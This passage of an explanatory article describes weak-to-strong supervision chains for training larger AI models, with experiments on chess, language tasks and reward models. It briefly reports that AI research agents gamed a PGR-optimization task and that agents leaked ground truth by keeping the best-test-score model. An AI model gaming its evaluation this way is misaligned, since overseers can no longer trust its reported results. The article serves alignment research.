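# Supervising stronger AI models through a chain of intermediate-sized models

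## What a supervision chain is and how its success is measured

A supervision chain is a method of training a large AI model when the only available supervisor is much less capable than the model. The supervisor provides training answers for a model slightly larger than itself, that model does the same for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. Researchers also call the method bootstrapping. It comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

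Developers steer language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a case where they can't, in which an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code and no reviewer can reliably say whether it follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) repeat the warning for AI agents that do alignment research, whose errors flawed human judgment can miss on tasks that are hard to supervise.

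Remedies are hard to test directly on people, because nobody has an answer key for questions that people cannot check. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small model to stand in for the person and a large model to stand in for a system that becomes more capable than the person. They chose tasks for which they already had the correct answers, so they could score the results.

### The three-model experiment

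Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Finetuning is a shorter, later stage that trains the model on examples of a particular task. A label is the answer that accompanies an example in finetuning, such as the best move in a chess position. Ground truth means the correct answers.

The experiment then needs three models:

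1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that researchers finetune on ground truth. It answers a separate set of examples, and its answers, some of them wrong, become the weak labels.
2. The strong student is a large pretrained model that researchers finetune on the weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model, finetuned on ground truth instead. Its score stands for what the large model can do under good supervision.

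Normally the student lands somewhere between the other two. Burns and colleagues express its position as the performance gap recovered, or PGR, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps both the set-up and the formula:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, then the student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap and PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, while 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

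PGR compares only total scores. On 100 questions, the student that scores 70 may have kept all 60 of the supervisor's correct answers and fixed 10 of its 40 mistakes, or it may have fixed 25 mistakes and gotten 15 of the 60 wrong. PGR is 0.5 in both cases. The difference matters in a chain because any remaining mistakes go into the next model's training labels. An inherited error is an earlier supervisor's mistake that a later student repeats.

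PGR also includes ability that the large model had before it was trained on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its weak supervisor, a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size), averaged 43.1% on a set of multiple-choice tests. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 73.8% with no finetuning, 74.7% after finetuning on the weak labels, and 81.2% after finetuning on ground truth. That gives a PGR of 0.83, but the large model would have scored 0.81 with no finetuning at all. The paper therefore reports a different measure, called recovery, which uses the large model's score before finetuning as the starting point instead of the weak supervisor's. Recovery here is only 0.12, so comparing recovery in one study with PGR in another would be seriously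 misleading.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds another measure, the "outperforming ratio", which compares the strong student with a large model finetuned only on the few correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. If the ratio is below 1, finetuning the large model directly on those labels works better than using the weak supervisor.

AI agents have since begun to optimize PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a contest on one pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and agents running Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the task in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production. A high PGR on one pair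 of models and one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what to expect on others.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor, and why it may not

Any PGR above zero is surprising, because the student trains on the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and nothing in that training marks which answers are wrong.

The usual explanation is that the student learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and the weak labels only indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. For example, a large model trained on millions of chess games may need little more than an indication that it should give the best move rather than the move a typical player would make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after being trained by a teacher with 70%. To explain how this can happen, the paper examines complementary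 knowledge. If the two models get different questions right, the student can gain from the teacher while keeping some of what it already knew.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining fairly directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They finetuned 154 saved copies of one model and 317 of another, each from a different moment in pretraining, on labels from a much smaller supervisor. The task was to predict which of two responses people had judged more helpful or more harmless. Only the later copies beat the supervisor, and their scores then levelled off. The model's size and design stayed the same within each series, so the extra pretraining is the natural explanation for the improvement.

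Finetuning also pushes the student in the opposite direction, toward imitation, because it trains the student to reproduce its labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weakly labelled data, the student should end up as a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero. How fast this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Scattered mistakes follow no rule, so the student cannot learn anything general from them. But it can learn a systematic mistake, such as capturing a piece whenever possible, from a modest number of examples. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats imitation as a major concern, because a student that copies its supervisor will still fail on the hard problems the supervisor could not answer.

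Researchers limit how much the student imitates its supervisor mostly by stopping finetuning early. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a well-pretrained student quickly improved on its supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's error as finetuning continued. Using too many weakly labelled examples can have the same effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues for an intermediate number, and cites studies of language models in which adding more examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

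### The chain as an algorithm

A supervision chain repeats the weak-to-strong step over a series of pretrained models $M_1, M_2, \ldots, M_n$, ordered from smallest to largest.

1. Finetune $M_1$ on ground truth.
2. Let $M_1$ label a fresh batch of examples.
3. Finetune $M_2$ on those labels.
4. Let $M_2$ label another fresh batch, and finetune $M_3$ on the result.
5. Continue up to $M_n$, and score it against ground truth on test examples that none of the models trained on.

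The chain uses correct answers only to train the first model and to score the last. Only labels pass from one model to the next. Each student has its own pretraining, so every step may add knowledge that the previous model lacked. Paul Christiano wrote about versions of this idea in 2018 and 2019, before the experiments. A chain is worth trying because on some tasks PGR is high when the two models are close in size and low when they are far apart.

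In an invented example, the supervisor still scores 60%, the largest model's ceiling is still 80%, and direct supervision still gives 70%, but the chain adds one intermediate model with a ceiling of 70%. If each step recovers 0.8 of its own gap, the intermediate model reaches 68% and the largest reaches 77.6%, a PGR of 0.88 for the whole chain. If each step recovers only 0.3, the scores are 63% and 68.1%, so the chain does worse than direct supervision. The two methods give the same result when each step recovers about 0.38 of its gap.

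That bar is probably too low. The calculation treats the intermediate model's labels as if they were as useful as any other labels of the same accuracy, but the model's mistakes include ones it inherited. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in mathematics. In its version of the step, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores them piece by piece. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 39.8% and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached 53.0%. Each of the two then taught a 3-billion-parameter student, and the better model's student scored slightly lower, at 60.4% against 61.4%.

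### What the designer has to choose

Adding steps to a chain narrows the size gap between neighbouring models, but each step also adds a round of labelling in which errors can enter. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate sizes between the smallest and the largest model in their chess experiment. Bao and colleagues compared chains that use every available size with chains that skip some, and the longer chains ended with slightly lower results.

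Choosing intermediate teachers by accuracy can backfire. Bao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student under two teachers. One was a 3-billion-parameter model whose training they had cut short at a score of 66.0%, and the other was a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 63.6%. The student reached 73.8% under the 3-billion-parameter teacher and 77.5% under the smaller, less accurate one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. A student absorbs some of its supervisor's errors and filters out others. Only the absorbed errors affect the student, and their share cannot be determined from the supervisor's accuracy.

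Burns and colleagues used 50,000 new chess puzzles for labeling at every step. Reusing puzzles would save data, but a model that labels the same puzzles it trained on may just reproduce the labels it was given, including any errors.

Labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is the supervisor's single best answer. A soft label gives the probability the supervisor assigns to each answer. This lets the student distinguish a 95% answer from a 55% one, but it also gives the student more of the supervisor's behavior to copy. Burns and colleagues used hard labels for chess moves and soft ones for yes-or-no language tasks.

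Finally, the designer can pass on every label, which makes a naive chain, or throw some away. The simplest filter keeps the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% correct, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use a trust function, a small network that estimates whether a label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations (the numbers the supervisor computes while producing an answer). Training the trust function requires some ground truth, though this can come from a different dataset of the same kind.

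### Other meanings of "bootstrapping"

In statistics, bootstrapping means drawing many random samples, with replacement, from one dataset to see how much an estimate varies. This sense is unrelated to supervision, but a paper can use both. Bao and colleagues bootstrap their models up a chain and also report bootstrap intervals for their fitted curves.

The other sense is self-training, which is easier to confuse with a chain. One model labels examples, trains on its own labels, and repeats. Burns and colleagues use a related technique in a separate method, with a loss that mixes the weak labels with the student's own predictions. They call it a self-bootstrapping loss. Self-training can make a model more consistent, but only a supervision chain adds a larger model with more pretraining at each step.

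### Two baselines

A chain should be compared with direct supervision, in which $M_1$ labels examples for $M_n$ with no models in between. Outperforming $M_1$ is not enough to justify a chain, because direct supervision usually achieves that too. Direct supervision also needs only one round of student training, while a chain needs several. In the chess experiment of Burns and colleagues, the chain used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles and direct supervision used 50,000.

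Chains beat direct supervision from the smallest model in chess in 2023, but all eight chains that Bao and colleagues ran on mathematics problems scored below it. For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, the main method gave 76.8% with the full chain and 77.7% with direct supervision. Each figure comes from one run, so the 0.9-point gap means little by itself, but eight results in the same direction are stronger evidence. Scores rose at every step of the chain, so it would have looked like a success without the direct baseline.

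A chain should also beat direct supervision from the best intermediate model available. Suppose a chain ends with an 8-billion-parameter model teaching a 14-billion-parameter one, and the final student does better than one taught directly by the smallest model. The 8-billion-parameter model could just be a better teacher than the smallest one, however it was trained. If so, a developer who already has a decent teacher of that size can skip the lower steps. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filtered chess chain, the largest student solved 44.1% of the puzzles after one step from the smallest teacher, 46.1% after one step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 48.2% at the end of the chain. The chain gained 4.1 points over the smallest teacher alone, and one step from the 8-billion-parameter teacher gave about half of that gain.

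## The first test: chess, language tasks and reward models in 2023

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI published an experiment that tested the supervision chain in practice. Earlier that year, the company had set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The team planned to first align a model good enough to do alignment research, which would then work out how to align more capable models. This plan was a chain of sorts, but Burns and colleagues, who belonged to the team, tested a much narrower version in which each model only supplies training labels for the next.

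Their models came from the family of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. All of them had the same general design and pretraining data, but pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Even a chain across this range would be coarse, since each of three equal steps would cross a roughly 200-fold difference in computation.

The team checked its results against ground truth many times while developing its methods, which can inflate scores. As a safeguard, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process. Chains of models also run this risk. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that trained many copies of a model, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation, so ground truth leaked into every round.

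### Chess puzzles as a test

The puzzles came from Lichess, a free chess website. Burns and colleagues wrote each position as the list of moves that led to it, and the model had to add the next move. A puzzle can require several moves, but only the first one counted. Lichess rates puzzles on the same kind of scale as players, based on who solves them. In an easy example, rated 695, Black's queen takes a rook with check. The answer to a hard one, rated 2253, is a queen move that captures nothing.

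The models had already learned a good deal of chess from their pretraining data, which included games between players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation. The moves in those games were often not the best ones, so the models could still learn from finetuning.

Each weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then labelled another 50,000 for its student at temperature 0, a setting that makes a language model always give its most probable answer. The student trained on those puzzles five times. Burns and colleagues then tested it on 5,000 others, so the standard error from the choice of test puzzles was about 0.7 percentage points or less. That figure does not include variation between training runs.

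### Direct supervision across small and large gaps

Before trying a chain, Burns and colleagues had supervisors of many sizes train students directly. On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

The larger students' accuracy levelled off, and in places perhaps declined, while their ceiling kept rising. A higher ceiling lowers PGR even if accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its students solve 30% whatever their size. A student with a ceiling of 50% then has a PGR of 0.33, and one with a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 0.17.

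Burns and colleagues found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer chess puzzles than the same pretrained models had before finetuning. Some of the room for improvement on chess therefore came from damage done by finetuning, which a better method could avoid.

Another of their experiments suggests where the damage might come from. They finetuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, in one version those rated 800 or lower. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before or slightly worse. A small supervisor presumably solves mostly easy puzzles, so a large student may learn little about hard positions even from its correct labels. An intermediate supervisor could supply correct answers to harder puzzles. This is a guess about why a chain might help. Burns and colleagues did not test it, and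 a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

### The chain on chess

Chess was a natural place to try a chain because PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones. Each chain had three rounds of weak-to-strong training, from $M_1$ through two intermediate sizes to the final student, $M_4$.

The chain raised PGR, most of all for the larger students. With a chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, but under direct supervision it flattened as the gap between supervisor and student grew. Burns and colleagues present these results as plots, without a table of exact values, so the direction and shape of the effect are clearer than its size in percentage points.

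The high PGR across small gaps came from supervisors that had trained on ground truth, and in a chain only $M_1$ has that advantage. $M_2$ and $M_3$ learn from imperfect labels and could have passed on enough inherited errors to cancel the benefit of the shorter steps, though on chess they evidently did not.

The final student trained on 50,000 labels under both direct supervision and the chain, but the chain as a whole used more weakly labelled puzzles and more computation. With direct supervision, the extra puzzles might have helped the student, or they might have made it copy a bad supervisor more faithfully. Every chain had three rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single intermediate model would have been enough.

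The experiment also covered only one game and one family of models. In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess again to test a chain that filters out labels likely to be wrong.

### Language tasks and reward models

Burns and colleagues had two other sets of tasks. One consisted of 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The other was reward modeling, predicting which of two responses people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these predictions guide the assistant's training. For this task, they used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

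In preliminary experiments, they found that chains brought small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling, but they give no figures.

| Task | PGR under direct supervision | PGR as the student grows | Effect of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% across small gaps | Falls | Clear gain, especially for larger students |
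| Language tasks | Above 20% even across very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Small gain, preliminary |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant | No gain, preliminary |

Burns and colleagues suggest that a chain helps where direct PGR falls as the gap widens. It fell on chess, so several small steps had an advantage over one large one, but it rose or stayed about the same on the other tasks, where small steps had no such advantage. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and with only three kinds of task, many others would fit as well. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they call it a conjecture.

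For language tasks the explanation seems incomplete, because the gap can widen with either a larger student or a smaller supervisor. PGR rose with the size of the student, but it also rose with the size of the supervisor, so replacing a small supervisor with a larger one should have helped the final student. A chain makes that replacement, but its larger supervisor has learned from weak labels instead of ground truth. Perhaps errors inherited from those labels cancelled most of the benefit.

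The research group EleutherAI finetuned an 8-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, had the student relabel its own training examples, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. Two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent improvement across 21 language datasets. Relabelling alone apparently does little on such tasks, so any gains from a chain would have to come from what the larger models add. Burns and colleagues saw early gains from chains when they trained only a simple classifier on top of frozen models, but the gains were small with full finetuning.

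The explanation better fits the mathematics chains that Bao and colleagues ran in 2026, all of which did worse than direct supervision. When their smallest teacher trained larger students directly, scores kept rising with student size, from 61.4% at 3 billion parameters to 72.7% at 7 billion and 77.7% at 14 billion, so there was no plateau for a chain to overcome. They also used a different training method, so the change of task may not fully explain the different outcome.

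Image recognition would be a good place to test the explanation. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%, to supervise two newer models:

- The weaker one reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%.
- The stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%.

PGR fell as the student got stronger, as it did on chess, so a chain should help. If the weaker student had then labeled images for the stronger one, that step would have needed a PGR of only about 25% to beat direct supervision. Burns and colleagues do not report trying this.

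Reward modeling probably had a different problem. PGR was low even between models of similar size, so each step of a chain would gain little. Burns and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models did not represent people's preferences between chatbot responses very clearly. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without the human ratings, and this raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Adding an intermediate model does not make the final student represent those preferences more clearly.

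In December 2023, the team concluded that chains are useful for some tasks, but that "naive bootstrapping alone will not be enough" when a model is far more capable than its supervisor. OpenAI's announcement, by Burns and colleagues, was slightly more positive, listing chains among the approaches with "signs of life". In the conference version, the team dropped the negative conclusion and called chains promising rather than plausible. They also added the open question of whether a chain leads to model collapse, the gradual loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. The chain results are the same in both versions, so the change in tone is no reason to think better of the method.

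### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

The size gap between supervisor and student may matter because it affects how the student's accuracy changes late in finetuning. Burns and colleagues tracked the accuracy of their reward models during training. Students close in size to their supervisor usually kept improving. Students of much smaller supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before they had gone through the data once. They probably learned the task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards. This is an unusual form of overfitting because it doesn't require the student to see any example twice.

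A chain replaces one large gap with several small ones, so it could keep every student in the range where further training helps. But the curves come from reward modeling, where the chain brought no gain. Overfitting also explains little of the shortfall there. Burns and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at its best point, which they could identify only by using the ground truth, would raise PGR by about 5 points. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task.

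Overfitting did more harm on language tasks. Stopping training at the best moment gave a PGR 15 points higher than finishing the run, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, a rule that needs no ground truth.

Burns and colleagues do not show such curves for chess. They trained their reward models for one epoch and their language models for two with early stopping, but their chess models for five without early stopping. If distant students overfit on chess as they did on reward modeling, shorter training might have given direct supervision some of the improvement that the chain achieved. A direct student trained with early stopping would be a fairer baseline for the chain and would take little compute to train.

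Evidence also suggests that copying the supervisor does not fully explain the chess results. On all three kinds of task, larger students agreed with a given supervisor less often than smaller students did. The largest chess students therefore copied their supervisor less, yet they did not solve many more puzzles. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can avoid its supervisor's mistake and still make a different one.

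Results also depend on how easily the student can copy its supervisor's mistakes, not only on how many there are. In one experiment on language tasks, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. In another, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as a real supervisor's. These errors had no pattern for the student to learn, and it became substantially more accurate than its labels.

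Later research has found overfitting to weak labels on other tasks, and Yao and colleagues call the student's slide back toward the supervisor's level widely documented. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found this overfitting in mathematics. They also found that removing wrong labels can leave lower-quality questions, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of 100% on some models.

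How much early stopping matters may depend on the amount of data. In the mathematical analysis of *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with abundant weakly labelled data can outperform its supervisor if training stops early enough. With less data, early stopping is not strictly necessary. It is therefore unclear from theory whether five passes over 50,000 chess puzzles were too many.

### The confidence loss, a rival without intermediate models

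On language tasks another method did far better than the chain. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary confidence loss, and it is the "self-bootstrapping" loss that mixes weak labels with the student's own predictions. In ordinary finetuning the student trains toward the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss it trains toward

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" on question $x$, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the student's answer counts.

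Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary finetuning pulls the student down toward 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the highest value used for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. Burns and colleagues start $\alpha$ at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training so the student can first learn from the supervisor what the task is.

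For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the gain from stopping training at the best moment, rather than using the weak labels to decide when to stop, fell from 15 points of PGR to about 5. These are large effects for a method that trains the student only once. They suggest that the large model already had most of the relevant knowledge for many of the language tasks, and that the main obstacle was being trained to agree with its supervisor.

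When the two models were close in size, the confidence loss often made no difference or did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning. It also depends on a rounding rule that counts exactly half of each batch of answers as "yes". This rule suits a balanced set of yes-or-no questions but has no obvious equivalent for chess, where the model writes out one of many possible moves. The best results for the chain and for the confidence loss therefore come from different tasks, and they don't show which method is better in general. A developer could also use both, with a confidence loss at each step of a chain.

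Follow-up evidence on smaller models is weak. EleutherAI found that a version of the confidence loss beat ordinary finetuning on 16 of its 21 datasets, but its two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, too high to rule out chance. This does not contradict the original result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect.

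Neither method solved reward modeling. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement that the confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The closest later test is the contest at Anthropic in which AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the larger model's own judgment. The improvement was half a percentage point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they had asked the larger model for its judgment as a forced choice between A and B, which gave signals too weak to correct the labels.

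## A 2026 chess chain that filters each teacher's labels

Filtering out wrong labels has worked better on chess. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Uzunoğlu and colleagues presented a chain in which each teacher labels a large pool of puzzles and the next student trains only on the labels most likely to be correct. The final model solved 48.2% of the test puzzles. A naive chain of the same models solved 39.1%, one percentage point more than direct supervision. Most of the improvement comes from the filter, which also works without a chain.

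### How a trust function works

A language model's activations form one list of numbers per layer for every token, a word or piece of a word. They can contain signs that an answer is wrong even when nothing in the answer gives it away. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use them as follows:

1. The teacher reads a puzzle and writes a move.
2. The researchers save the last layer's activations at the final token of the move. In the smallest model, that is a list of 1,024 numbers.
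3. They repeat this on puzzles with known solutions and train a small network, the trust function, to predict from the activations whether the move is right. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the move is correct.
4. The teacher labels a separate pool of puzzles, and the trust function scores every label without using the solutions.
5. The student trains on the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.

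A common measure for such scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.96 with activations from the end of the written move, but only 0.74 with activations from the end of the puzzle text, before the model had written anything. So the trust function seems to use information about the particular move, not just the puzzle's difficulty.

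The filter also needs a fair amount of ground-truth labels for training. Its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. On the data for the main experiment, the AUC was 0.91, and about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct.

A simpler filter, which used the probability the teacher gave to its move, worked slightly better than the trust function for a student with 4 billion parameters. The student solved 36.9% of puzzles with the simpler filter and 35.4% with the trust function. But a 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% with the trust function and only 37.5% with the simpler filter, which was less than the 38.1% it solved with randomly chosen labels. When the researchers had the teacher state its confidence in words and filtered by that, the larger student solved only 33.4%.

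Neither filter depends on what the student already knows. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a method that trains a classifier to recognize the questions a student can already answer, then uses the student's own answers for those and weak labels only for the rest. The method covers a single step, but a chain could combine it with a trust function.

### The models and the data

The chain uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models in order of size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each puzzle lists the pieces and their squares, and an answer counts only if it matches the official solution. With pretraining alone, the models scored about 0%, often because they failed to write a valid move. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore briefly finetuned the smallest model on 10,000 labelled puzzles, which raised its score to 6.9%, before using it as a teacher.

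A teacher with only 6.9% accuracy would have to label about 690,000 puzzles to produce 50,000 labels that are 95% correct. Lichess publishes just over six million puzzles, so chess has enough, but many other tasks would not.

The labels were probably better than 6.9% suggests, though. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.113 for this trust function. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the function's scores and the truth (1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If only 6.9% of the labels had been correct, giving every label a score of 0.069 would have produced a better Brier score, 0.064. The puzzles used to test the trust function must have included a larger share of correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not explain the difference or give the size of the pool at each step.

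The paper also doesn't list the exact sequence of models. It reports chain results for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model scored differently in the chain than when the smallest model supervised it directly, so presumably another model came between them. Qwen3 also has a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which would fit there and give a chain of four steps.

It is also unclear whether each teacher gets its own trust function. Uzunoğlu and colleagues mention training several, which would be hard to avoid because larger models have longer lists of activations. Keras' *Qwen3Backbone model*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library, gives maximum lengths of 1,024 and 2,560 for text-embedding versions of the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models. A trust function built for the shorter list can't take the longer one as input.

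Training a trust function for a new teacher requires puzzles with known solutions, because the function learns from examples of that teacher's right and wrong moves. The same puzzles could be reused for every teacher. Still, this chain apparently uses ground truth at each step, whereas an ordinary chain uses it only to train the first model.

### What the filter adds and what the chain adds

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved.

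| Training method | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision from 0.6 billion, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Naive chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Direct supervision from 0.6 billion, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| One step from 8 billion, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| 50,000 puzzles with correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

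For the largest student, filtering the smallest model's labels improved on direct supervision by 6.0 points. Replacing the smallest model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher added another 2.0 points, and training that teacher through the chain added 2.1 more.

The last of these gains probably reflects a better teacher. The 8-billion teacher in the one-step comparison seems to have had only the brief finetuning on 10,000 labelled puzzles that Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe for their chess teachers. They do not give its score, but a 4-billion model trained on 10,000 labelled puzzles solved 28.4%, while the 8-billion teacher in the chain solved 40.1%. A stricter test would compare the chain's teacher with an 8-billion teacher trained on 50,000 correct answers, which would solve about 37%.

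A gain of 2.1 points is also close to what an unimportant change in training can produce. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues doubled the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles, scores fell from 27.4% to 25.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on filtered labels, and from 38.7% to 36.3% for a 4-billion-parameter student trained on correct answers. More data of the same kind should not make a model worse, so these drops are probably mostly training noise.

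The choice of test puzzles matters much less. The published scores imply a test set of roughly 14,600 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Each score is also the best of three settings for how randomly the model picks its moves, so all the scores are slightly too high. The 6.0-point gain from filtering and the filtered chain's 4.1-point lead over filtered direct supervision are large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs to be repeated before the 2.1-point difference can be trusted.

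Without a filter, the chain added 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student, 0.5 for the 8-billion one and 1.0 for the 14-billion one. With a filter, it added 1.5, 2.1 and 4.1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this pattern snowballing, and it would make sense if filtering kept a teacher's mistakes from reaching the next student. But for the smallest student, the chain gained more without the filter, so the evidence for snowballing comes mainly from the last two steps.

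It isn't surprising that the naive chain gained so little. In the 2023 chess experiment, direct supervision levelled off as students grew, which left room for a chain to help. Here the scores under direct supervision kept rising, from 27.0% to 33.7% to 38.1%, and the last score is within two points of what the same student reached when trained on correct answers. The chain also covered a much narrower range of model sizes than in 2023, with its largest Qwen3 model having about 23 times as many parameters as its smallest.

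Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their chain only on Qwen3 models and only on chess, but the OLMo2 models they also trained would have tested it better. Under direct supervision with filtered labels, students from this Allen Institute for AI model family with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 37.4%, 41.2% and 41.5% of the puzzles. When trained on correct answers, the same models solved 37.7%, 52.9% and 54.5%. Supervision from the smallest model stopped improving results while the larger models could clearly do more, which is the situation in which Burns and colleagues expected intermediate models to be useful.

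### How a student can beat "ground truth"

The filtered chain's 48.2% is well above the 40.0% that the same model reached on ground truth. This is possible because 40.0% need not be the model's limit. That baseline came from a single pass through 50,000 ordinary labelled puzzles, and more puzzles, better-chosen puzzles or a different training recipe might have raised it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model reached 54.5% when trained on the same number of correct answers, so a model of about that size can learn more chess than the Qwen3 baseline suggests.

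The baseline student trains on a random sample of 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. The filtered student trains on the same number, but its puzzles are selected from a much larger pool and only most of their answers are correct. To separate the effect of the selection from that of the answers, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen from the smallest teacher's pool and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The 14-billion-parameter student then solved 43.6%, nearly 4 points more than the baseline and almost as much as the 44.1% it reached on the teacher's own moves. Nearly all of the advantage over the baseline therefore came from the choice of puzzles.

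The usual measures are unreliable in this case. If 40.0% counts as the strong ceiling, the filtered chain has a PGR of 1.25, which would mean the student had recovered more ability than the model has. The recovery measure starts from the model's score before finetuning, which is 0% on chess, so it counts learning to write a valid move as recovered chess ability. Even unfiltered labels from the smallest teacher give the largest student a recovery of 95.5%, so a high recovery is a poor measure of how much chess those labels taught it.

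The result is still useful to someone with 50,000 labelled puzzles. Training the large model on them directly would give about 40%. If the trust function needs no more labels than that, the puzzles are more useful for training a filter. This also requires a huge supply of unlabelled puzzles and a student that gains more from good selection than from seeing every kind of position.

### What the filter selects

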